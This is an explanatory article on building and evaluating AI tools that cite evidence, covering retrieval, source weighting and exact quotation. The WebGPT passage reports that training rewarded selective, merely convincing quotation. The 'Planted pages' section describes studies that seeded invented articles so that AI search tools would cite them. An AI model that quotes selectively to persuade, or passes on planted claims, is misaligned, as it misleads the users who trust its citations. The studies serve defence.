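# AI tools that help people check evidence: how to build them and how to tell whether they work

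## What makes an AI answer checkable

AI tools that help people check evidence answer a question and give readers ways to test the answer, such as links to documents, quoted passages and sometimes an outline of the reasoning. Chatbots, search engines and research services for lawyers and doctors now offer some version of this. Readers need these aids because of how language models, the programs that write the answers, produce text.

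Developers train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. The model then writes an answer by making one prediction at a time and adding each to the text so far. Further training makes its answers more useful and more often true. But the same procedure produces both true and false sentences in grammatical, well-organised prose, so a wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers call false but plausible output a hallucination.

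People catch some hallucinations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% recalled encountering a hallucination, and more than half of that group had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. But such a survey can't count errors that respondents didn't notice, and a false sentence in an otherwise good answer is presumably among the most likely to be missed.

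AI models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall in which right answers gain points, wrong answers lose them and refusals don't change the score. Its page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or withheld. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which the firm published in November, gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the firm had reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 50%.

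Readers will usually want to know what share of a model's answers are wrong. The 59% for Astra doesn't measure that, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. Leaving partial answers aside, that is 12 wrong out of 91, or 13%. Gemini 4 Argon answered only 48% correctly but gave about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions, which is 4% of what it answered.

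Neither percentage applies to everyday use, because the models answer from memory and Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Results have also improved since the firm launched the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), when all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Still, readers can't tell Fable's 12 wrong answers from its 79 right ones by the wording alone, so they need something outside the text to check them against.

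### An invented example and the basic terms

The following case is invented. A town has closed some residential streets to through traffic, and someone asks an AI tool whether this low-traffic zone cut road injuries. The tool finds three documents:

- A, a council report, in which injuries in the zone fall from 120 to 90;
- B, a university study, with no rise in injuries on the roads along the zone's boundary;
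- C, a newspaper piece on residents' views, which gives no majority for or against.

The tool answers:

> Injuries in the zone fell by 25% [A]. The zone caused the fall [A]. Injuries on boundary roads did not rise [B][C]. Most residents support the zone.

Each of these four sentences is a *statement*. A *claim* is the smallest part of a statement that can be true or false by itself. Each of the four statements contains one claim, but "injuries fell by 25% after the council closed twelve streets" would contain at least two, and a source might support the first but not the second. A *source* is a document outside the model that an answer points to, and a *passage* is the part of a source that is relevant to a claim, usually a paragraph or less. In document A, the passage would be the few lines with the two injury counts, which a reader can use to redo the arithmetic.

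*Retrieval* means searching a collection or the web for passages, which the tool then gives to the model. The model writes a *grounded answer* from these passages, and the answer should contain only what they support. A *deep research agent* runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations.

A passage *supports* a claim if a careful reader would accept that, according to the passage, the claim is true. A mistaken passage can therefore support a false claim. A *verifier* is a model or program that decides whether a passage supports a claim.

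*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, so uncited or badly sourced statements lower it. *Citation precision* is the share of an answer's citations that help support the statement they are attached to, so irrelevant links lower it. *Citation faithfulness* is whether the model relied on the cited source to produce the statement or added the citation to something it would have written anyway.

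The remaining terms describe the person who reads the answer. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. The *error detection rate* is the share of wrong AI answers that a person correctly rejects. Someone who rejects every answer has a perfect error detection rate but gets no use out of the tool, so a high rate means little unless we also know how many right answers that person rejected.

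### Four conditions

A reader can properly check an AI answer when its sources exist and open, contain what the answer attributes to them, and are good evidence, and when checking them takes less work than doing the research oneself.

For an answer to be checkable, the sources it cites must exist. A language model can compose a reference the same way it composes a sentence, so it may give a plausible author, journal and year for an article that doesn't exist. A real source is little more help if the reader can't open it because the link is dead or the article is behind a paywall.

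A citation error is harder to notice when the document is real but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. The link works and the title fits the subject, so readers can detect the error only by finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the statement.

A passage can match a statement word for word and still be poor evidence for it. A company's press release can support, in the sense defined above, the claim that the company's product is safe, but it may not give anyone a reason to believe it. The quality of evidence also depends on the claim. Interviews with five residents are good evidence that some residents object to a scheme, but nearly worthless as evidence about the majority. A set of citations can also be poor evidence, even if each one holds up separately, when the tool has picked the one favourable study out of ten.

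An answer can meet all the criteria so far and still take too much work to check. If it correctly cites a 200-page report but gives no page number, the reader has to redo much of the research. This is especially serious because few readers open sources at all. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on systems that write text with evidence and found that 43% cited evidence by whole document, 40% by paragraph, and only 12% by sentence. According to the survey, quotations and highlighting let readers identify the supporting words directly, which an ordinary in-line citation does not do.

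### When a check pays

The condition about cost has a simple form. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if the reader acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking, with *L* and *c* in the same unit. A check pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an AI answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste 60 minutes of the reader's work. Not checking would then waste an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so a check is worth doing only if it takes less than 6 minutes.

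This version assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only half of them, the left-hand side falls to 3 minutes and the 4-minute check is no longer worth doing. *c* also has an upper limit, because a reader who could research the question in 8 minutes has no use for a 10-minute check, however large the loss from an error.

The inequality implies that as models improve and *p* falls, fewer checks are worth making. At a 2% chance of error, the reader in the example should spend no more than 72 seconds on a check. Unless tool builders reduce checking time at least as fast as the error rate falls, a sensible reader will check less and less and miss the remaining errors, though these may be rare.

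It also helps to keep *p* and *L* separate, which people do not always do. About 11% of the participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues reported adjusting their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and gave a figure of 70–80% for information that had to be correct. This is a reasonable habit, but the chance that a given answer is wrong (*p*) does not depend on what the reader plans to do with it. Higher stakes increase the loss (*L*), and therefore how much checking is worthwhile.

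Research on AI explanations arrived at much the same argument before cited answers became common. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations seldom help people who make decisions with AI advice because an explanation helps only so far as it lets the person verify the advice. They checked 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three the pair did better, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already known, and it is easier to fit a theory to known results than to predict new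 ones.

One of their examples applies directly to citations. An AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his place and date of birth. Another AI labels a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends in disappointment. Both AIs highlight text, but readers can check the answer from the highlighted words alone only in the Einstein example.

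In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reduce overreliance by making an AI's answers easier to check. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on about a fifth of the mazes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. The path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares. Tracing a drawn path is much less work than solving a maze of that size, whereas a small maze takes little effort to solve without help.

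The other results fit the same account, in which people check more when *c* is low and when more depends on the result. When the researchers gave the path in words ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace square by square, overreliance was higher than with the drawn path and no lower than with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

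Mazes are easier to check than citations, however, because every wrong path went through a wall, which anyone can recognise. A citation that fails to support its statement has no such obvious sign of error. A correct path also proves that the exit is right, whereas a supporting passage proves only that the source contains the claim, which is why Fok and Weld limit their Einstein example to trusted sources. They also point out that an illegal path does not show that the maze has no solution. By the same reasoning, a bad citation does not show that the claim is false, so a reader who finds one has spent time on the check and still has the research to do.

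Some claims can't be checked with a single citation. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. They conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Claims about "the best-supported treatment" or "the main cause" also compare alternatives, so a tool that cites evidence only for its own choice has not made them checkable.

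The argument about checking time also complicates the idea of overreliance. In the example above, the reader who declines a 10-minute check is acting sensibly but will still accept a wrong answer one time in ten. Under the usual definition, that counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. They argue that if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is the correct policy even when it errs. They would judge reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better. Their objection seems right about the reader, but it does not excuse the tool's design. If the designers had cut the check from ten minutes to four, the same reader would have had good reason to check and a chance of catching the error.

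## Finding the evidence and judging its sources

A reader can check only the sources a tool has found, so every later check depends on retrieval. Most tools retrieve in stages. They turn the question into queries, rank the documents in a collection against each query, sometimes reorder the top-ranked ones with a slower model, and pass a few passages to the model that writes the answer.

### From question to ranked list

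A question is often a poor search query because relevant documents may use different words. "Did the low-traffic zone cut road injuries?" shares almost no words with a report called "Casualty trends in filtered neighbourhoods". Tools therefore reword the question or split it into parts, such as what happened on boundary roads and what happened in other towns. They may also have a model draft a hypothetical answer and then search for documents that resemble it. The draft is likely to contain words that relevant documents use, but if it says that the zone worked, the search will tend to return documents that say the same.

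The standard method of keyword ranking is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It gives document *D* this score for query *Q*:

score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *len* / *avg*))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query, and *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It is usually ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and a word found in ten has a weight of 6.9.

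The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and corrects for document length. With *k* at 1.2, one occurrence in a document of average length counts as 1, ten count as just under 2, and no number of occurrences counts as more than 2.2. Long documents contain more words of every kind, so the formula compares the document's length (*len*) with the average (*avg*), and *b* sets how strong the correction is. With *b* at 0.75, one occurrence in a document twice the average length counts as 0.71.

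BM25 is fast, needs no training and works well for names, statute numbers and drug codes. A builder can also see why a document ranked where it did. But BM25 can do poorly on full-length documents if its settings don't suit them. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that choosing suitable values of *k* and *b* for these documents raised recall by 77% and the accuracy of the answers by 71%.

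Embeddings can match "casualties" with "injuries", which BM25 can't do. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The tool ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between each passage's vector and the query's. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. However, it's hard to tell why a passage ranked high, and a vector may not preserve an exact code or name.

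*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) compared the two methods on complex research questions, using a fixed collection of documents. When the whole question served as the query, BM25 returned 4.7% of the needed documents in its top 100 results, and the best embedding model returned 47.7%. Searching with the whole question puts BM25 at a disadvantage, because a long question contains many words that don't matter. On the same benchmark, *AgentIR* (2026) reports that agents writing their own queries found 43% to 47% of the documents with BM25, though they needed 31 to 42 searches per question.

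Many tools run both methods and merge the lists. A common way to merge them, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a document 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list. A document ranked fifth in both lists gets 0.031 points, while one ranked first in one list and fortieth in the other gets 0.026. Some tools don't use an index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests an agent that searches the files directly with terminal commands.

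A reranker then processes the query together with the top passages and reorders them. It can detect that a passage concerns the wrong town or only mentions the zone in passing, which a comparison of two separately computed vectors may miss. It has to process the candidates again for every query, so running it on a whole collection takes too much computation. It also can't recover a document that the first ranking left out.

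A deep research agent repeats the whole process, using what it has read to write the next query. It may read in the council report that injuries fell across the region, then search for regional figures that nobody had asked about. This takes more time and money, and citation accuracy can fall as agents search more.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often retrieve a relevant page but answer from the short extract in the search results. These answers were more likely to be out of date and to cite sources the model had not relied on. Letting an agent open full documents seems to help. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, agents that could do this searched less and found fewer of the relevant documents, but answered more questions correctly.

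### When the decisive study is missing

Suppose the council report in the low-traffic example credits the zone with the 25% fall in injuries, and the tool repeats this and cites the report. But a study that the tool never retrieved found the same fall in neighbouring towns without such a zone. The answer is wrong, but comparing its statements with the cited passages cannot expose the error, because every citation is accurate.

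*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) shows that checking whether sources support a brief's claims can fail to reveal that the brief missed key evidence. A small model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a published paper. The papers in that paper's reference list counted as the key sources, and all of them were in the search collection. The model received either these key papers or whatever the search returned. When it saw 1,500 characters of each source, the cited sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both conditions. But the briefs based on search results cited only 40% of the key papers, compared with 60% when the model was given them directly. Chaganti used another model to judge support. Many papers in a reference list are not decisive, so the 40% figure overstates how much important evidence was missing.

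A builder can measure missed evidence with questions whose key sources are already known. Chaganti splits the result into two factors:

share of key sources cited = share retrieved × share of those retrieved that the answer cites

If a search returns five of ten key sources and the answer cites four of those five, the shares are 0.5 and 0.8. Their product, 0.4, is the share of all key sources that the answer cites. Most of the loss comes from the search, which missed five sources, while the answer left out one that the search had found. The search also accounted for most of the loss in Chaganti's experiment, where it found less than half of the key papers and the model cited most of those.

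Systematic reviews, in which experts try to collect every relevant study, provide many such questions. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) used medical reviews by the Cochrane organisation. A single chatbot answer found 39% of the included studies on average, while all the answers together found 74%. Running a question several times and pooling the sources is therefore a simple way to find more studies, although about a quarter never appeared in any answer. The chatbots found larger studies more often, and these usually count for most in a review, so the omissions are slightly less serious than the percentages suggest.

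Most users' questions have no expert list to compare with. A builder can then run a second search worded for the opposite answer, such as "road injuries fell without low-traffic zones". If it finds strong sources that the first search lacked, the first search was incomplete. The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many sources both missed. If one finds 20 relevant sources, the other finds 15 and they share 10, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that the searches are independent, and two queries to the same index never quite are.

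Knowing which part of the tool failed also helps. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two reviewers examined answers about cancer patients. When the cited documents did not fully support an answer, the reviewers recorded whether the tool had misused the right document, had failed to retrieve it, or could not have found it because the information was missing from the patient's record. To catch the error in the low-traffic example, reviewers would also have to record the cause of wrong answers that the cited documents do support.

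Better retrieval would not remove all errors. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) counted 2,758 wrong answers among 6,000 from one system. For 45% of the wrong answers, the system had missed at least one of the paragraphs it needed, although all were available. For the other 55%, it had read every paragraph it needed. Scoring required an exact match, so some of this second group were probably correct answers worded differently.

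### Searching a vetted collection

A builder can also restrict the search to a collection that people have already vetted. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. They asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of about 6,000 claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They then repeated the test, giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles retrieved by embedding from a database of 24,451.

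Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup had a macro F1 of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. Each F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's uses of a rating that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces.

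The gain is less impressive than it looks, because each summary included PolitiFact's own verdict. For 96% of claims, the top three results included the summary for the claim being tested, so a model could score well by finding that summary and copying its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information and can reason well enough once they have it, but their experiment hardly tested reasoning. The errors that *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* found after complete reading also count against this conclusion.

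The 0.27 figure also comes from a model that couldn't search. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 0.50 from web search alone, while Google's search-enabled models did worse than their plain versions and rarely cited anything. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The claims were also old, and a new rumour has no PolitiFact article to retrieve. The study supports the narrower but useful conclusion that if reliable people have already answered a question, a tool that searches their work first will do much better than a model answering from memory.

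### Weighing the sources

Relevance scores don't measure the quality of evidence, so a builder needs separate rules for judging quality. For a claim about causes, study design matters most. Counting injuries before and after the zone opened can't separate the zone's effect from a general fall in injuries. A comparison with similar streets elsewhere can partly separate the two, and a trial that chose the streets at random would do so best. For a claim about what residents think, how researchers chose the survey respondents matters more.

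A tool should record when the researchers collected the data, since a page from this year may repeat figures from 2015. A newer count, a correction or a retraction should replace the earlier claim, but a newer study isn't automatically better.

Sources that seem to conflict may be about different things. For example, one may cover all injuries and another only serious ones. If the conflict is real, the answer should show both results and how the studies differ. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) recommends that AI search tools highlight disagreement between reputable sources. The researchers ran 24,000 Google queries across 243 countries and found that the AI answers were less varied than ordinary results and cited more low-credibility sources.

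Independence is the easiest of these to get wrong, because ten links look like a lot of evidence even if they all repeat one study. Suppose a study's result is three times as likely if the zone works as if it doesn't. That study multiplies the odds that the zone works by 3, and ten independent studies like it multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten pages that repeat one study multiply them only by 3. A tool can group pages that share a sample size, a set of figures or a trial registration number, and count the groups. Two papers that analyse the same data in different ways provide more evidence than one study but less than two independent ones.

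### Planted pages

People who want to influence AI answers can themselves publish the sources that those answers cite. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten AI search tools cited, then tried to post on 22 of the publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites. On 15 of these platforms, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium.

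Next they wrote articles on three topics and published each on nine platforms. The first topic was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The second was an invented keyboard, and the third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers, to which they added an invented statistic. The table shows results for the first seven days. The percentages cover only tools that cited an article at least once, counting from the day each tool first did so.

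| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

All four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) cited the invented concept. Only Perplexity cited an article on the debate, and none of the four cited the keyboard. Liu and colleagues also planted ten more invented topics, including a soymilk shop and a theme park, with three posts each on the platforms that had worked best. Nine of these ten, however, reached at least one tool, and the typical topic reached about half of the tools.

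Perplexity cited the invented concept in 37% of its later answers but never repeated an invented detail. The citations don't necessarily mean that the answers endorsed the concept. The researchers didn't measure whether answers presented the material as true, so an answer that called the concept doubtful could still count.

A scarcity of other sources probably explains much of the difference between the concept and the debate, though Liu and colleagues did not isolate a cause. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied scarcity directly in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* by publishing one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage. These pages surfaced in 31% of tests, and only 27% of the answers that cited or used them included a warning.

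Where an article is published also affects how soon tools cite it. In all five matched comparisons, articles on platforms that the tools already cited often appeared first, while 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. A tool could warn readers when all its support comes from recent posts or from one origin. Liu and colleagues suggest spreading citations over more sites, but they haven't tested this, and it could exclude the one site that specializes in the subject.

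### Tracing a claim to its origin

Grouping copies and spotting planted pages both require knowing where a claim began. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that would trace any claim a reader comes across to its origin. The software would split a document into its smallest claims and tag each as new or borrowed, and as a matter of fact or opinion. For each borrowed claim, it would then follow citations from document to document until it reached original data. Where an author gives no source, it would estimate the likely one.

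The result is a network of claims and links. If a newspaper cites a blog, the blog cites a council web page and the council page cites the newspaper, the links form a circle that never reaches any data. The system would detect such circles, as well as groups of authors who prop up one another's work. It would score reliability by the quality of the sources at each level and adjust for conflicts of interest. A public database would store the results, and people could endorse or dispute individual links. Readers would see a short summary of why a claim seems reliable or contested, and could open the whole chain.

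Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but expects errors to accumulate. If a model follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a chain of five right only about 77% of the time. Covering everything would be expensive. The system would be most useful at a large scale, so its builders would get little early feedback on which design choices work. Forethought therefore suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a tool that splits text into claims, and comparing trial reliability scores with expert judgement.

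The reliability score is the part most open to dispute, because people can agree on what a document cites and still disagree about whom to trust. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut propose a similar system but would keep judgements of trust out of the shared database, so that each application could apply its own standards. This seems safer, because a dispute over one score would not discredit the record of who cited whom. Goldhaber and Sourbut think the biggest challenge may be getting people to use such a system at all, and they expect most readers to leave the tracing to their AI assistants.

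## Attaching a source to each statement

After retrieving passages, a tool has to link them to the statements in its answer. It can cite passages while it writes, find sources for a finished draft, or select quotations first and write only from those. Schreieder and colleagues found that, among methods that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing, 18% look for it afterwards, and 20% have the user supply the documents. Quotation features in 13% of the papers they reviewed.

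### Citing while writing

The tool numbers the retrieved passages and gives them to the model with the question, an instruction to cite, and perhaps an example or two. The model then writes, for example, "Injuries in the zone fell by 25% [1]", predicting the marker "[1]" just as it predicts the words. Software then turns each marker into a link.

When a model adds numbered citations as it writes, the work takes a single pass and the evidence is in the model's context throughout. Software can delete a marker such as [9] if there are only five passages, but it can't detect from the number alone that the model wrote [2] instead of [1]. Such errors are easy to make because "[2]" referred to a different document in every training text, so the marker itself carries almost no meaning.

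*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that ties each citation marker to the content of the passage it cites. A language model represents each word or marker as a vector, and C2-Cite replaces the vector for "[2]" with the average of the vectors for all the words in passage 2. At each step, a small classifier predicts whether a word or a citation should come next. If it predicts a citation, the model compares its current state with each passage's vector and cites the best match. Training also increases the model's attention to markers it has already written, which should keep the next words close to the cited source.

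Yu and colleagues tested C2-Cite with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. They scored citations by F1, which combines precision and recall. C2-Cite averaged 53.2, compared with 50.3 for Front, the best earlier method, and 32.8 for a model trained on the same kind of data without the new mechanism. Its average correctness was 24.3, compared with 20.7 for Front. The gains over Front are about 3 points in citation F1 and 4 in correctness, which the paper reports as relative gains of 5.8% and 17.4%.

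The experiments also suggest that learning to cite can make answers worse. When Yu and colleagues removed the citations from the training data, the model without the new mechanism gave more correct answers. On questions that ask for a list, plain Llama with five passages and an instruction to cite scored 18.6 for correctness, compared with 13.8 for C2-Cite.

### Writing first and finding sources afterwards

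In this method, the model first drafts an answer without citations. The tool then splits the draft into claims, searches for sources for each one, and attaches the passage that matches best. In a more careful version, a verifier checks each match, and the tool rewrites or deletes any claim that has no support. The procedure also works on text from elsewhere, such as a colleague's draft.

However, a search based on the draft tends to return documents that agree with it, as does a search based on a hypothetical answer. The citations may also be unfaithful, since the model wrote each statement before the tool found its source.

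Attaching the most similar passage to each statement after the answer is written works badly. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on its ALCE benchmark. ChatGPT answered from memory, and software then searched 100 retrieved passages for the closest match to each statement. Citation recall on ambiguous factual questions was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model saw five passages and cited them as it wrote. Yet the answers from memory were nearly as correct on these questions, and more correct on ALCE's other two sets. Many correct sentences didn't resemble any retrieved passage, so the software had nothing suitable to attach.

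### What the timing changes

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain general questions, and LongBench-Cite pairs them with long documents. The task in REASONS is to identify which paper a sentence in a scientific article should cite. FEVER contains short factual claims to verify. All but one of the methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

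The researchers scored citations against a list of expected ones. "Correctness" is the F1 score against that list, so it depends on finding the expected sources, whereas ALCE's scores depend on whether the cited sources support the statements. The paper defines "coverage" as the share of expected citations that appear in the response. It defines recall in almost the same words, but the two scores can differ widely (88% and 27% in one case), so it is unclear exactly what coverage measures.

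Each cell in the table gives coverage, then correctness, in per cent.

| Dataset | Plain retrieval, citing while writing | Plain retrieval, citing afterwards | Advanced method, citing while writing | Advanced method, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34 / 32 | 62 / 34 | 37 / 21 | 75 / 42 |
| LongBench-Cite | 58 / 17 | 78 / 9 | 65 / 12 | 78 / 12 |
| REASONS | 80 / 28 | 81 / 27 | 97 / 27 | 99 / 26 |
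| FEVER | 70 / 77 | 75 / 67 | 27 / 94 | 74 / 77 |

Saxena and colleagues report a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. Their plain-retrieval results, where timing is the main difference, mostly support this. Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets, and citing while writing gave higher correctness on three. The two advanced methods differ in more than timing, since one reasons step by step about the evidence and the other searches and checks repeatedly. Between these two, the trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures.

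Two annotators from a university library also judged a sample of answers and found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of the others. In both groups, though, around 40% of answers had a citation that was invented or outside the reference collection.

Retrieval made a bigger difference than timing. When tools cited while writing, retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%. On REASONS, correctness was 2% or 3% without retrieval and 27% or 28% with it, whichever approach the tool used. The one large exception was on ALCE, where adding retrieval to citing afterwards cut correctness from 88% to 34%. Saxena and colleagues don't explain this result. The 88% includes a precision of exactly 100%, so it is more likely to come from overly easy test conditions than from skilful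 citing.

Retrieval may also explain why citing afterwards did so much worse in the 2023 test, where the model wrote from memory. The later tools had retrieved passages to work with. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards where the stakes are high, and citing while writing for strict verification of single claims. Their advice rests on tests of one small model, so a builder should repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use.

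### Quoting first

A tool can also select its evidence before it writes an answer. The model reads the documents and selects the extracts that are relevant to the question, and software stores each extract with its location. The model then writes the answer with only the question and the stored extracts as input. If the model selected no extracts, the tool declines to answer.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, built at OpenAI. GPT-3 was given a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. When the model quoted a passage, the software saved it only if the text appeared on the current page. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the saved extracts. Human judges preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. When the citations were removed, judges preferred the model's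 answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

The model in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) returns exact extracts from research documents instead of writing an answer. If none of the documents answers the question, it returns an empty list. This rules out bad paraphrase, but readers have to combine the extracts themselves.

### How software can guarantee an exact quotation

Models often alter the words they quote. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested whether models reproduced parents' own words from ten interviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave exact quotes 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 47% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 41%. Ignoring punctuation raised the last two figures to 59%.

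A much larger check gave a better result. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched stored texts about plants and animals for 5.4 million quotations that a model had extracted, and found 90% of them word for word. Nearly half of the failures came from fields that the search didn't cover, so the true rate was probably higher.

The simplest safeguard is to search the stored document for each quotation and drop any that don't appear. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), software first converts curly quotation marks and unusual dashes to plain ones and collapses extra spaces. It then requires the quotation to appear as one unbroken stretch of at least two words and eight characters. Without the minimum length, a quotation such as "the" would match almost any document.

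Software can also prevent quotation errors while the model is writing. Once the model opens a quotation, the software allows only words, or pieces of words, that continue a passage from the source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that used this technique. Without it, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) applies a form of this constraint to tasks such as extracting contract clauses with their original line breaks.

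In a third method, software divides the document into numbered sentences, the model outputs a pointer such as "document A, sentences 14 to 15", and the software copies those sentences from the stored file. The model can point to the wrong sentences but can't change their wording.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how Claude attaches sources to its statements. Developers supply text or PDF files, which the system splits into sentences, or supply text they have already divided into blocks. Claude adds pointers to the sources as it writes, and software converts each pointer into the quoted text and its location. The location is a character range for plain text and a page range for a PDF. The system can't cite images, including scanned pages without extractable text.

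In May 2026, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents. It does not guarantee that every statement will have a citation. When developers use the feature to extract data, Anthropic tells them to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system ensures neither. If they request only structured data, the output may contain few or no citations.

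### What an exact quotation leaves open

An exact quotation can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the council reports that injuries fell from 120 to 90, then adds in the next sentence that they fell just as much across the whole town. A tool could quote the first sentence and omit the second. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encouraged such selective quotation, because it rewarded references that human judges would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly. They suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim, as do Menick and colleagues.

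*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* uses a model as an auditor that must confirm it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Software discards any claim that is missing either confirmation. For a numerical comparison, the system must also list every figure with its quotation and time period. These rules force the model to address each point, but they don't ensure that it judges correctly.

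A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a fair quotation, for example by crediting the zone with the fall in injuries. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used one model to judge clinical statements that other models had written, each with at least one exact quotation. Depending on the model that wrote them, only 36% to 79% of the statements met a strict standard of support, although 87% to nearly 100% met a lenient one. For two of the three models tested, long sentences did much worse than short ones. With GPT-5.4 mini, 77% of sentences under 25 words met the strict standard, compared with 52% of those with 35 or more. Shorter statements may therefore be easier to support, as well as easier to check.

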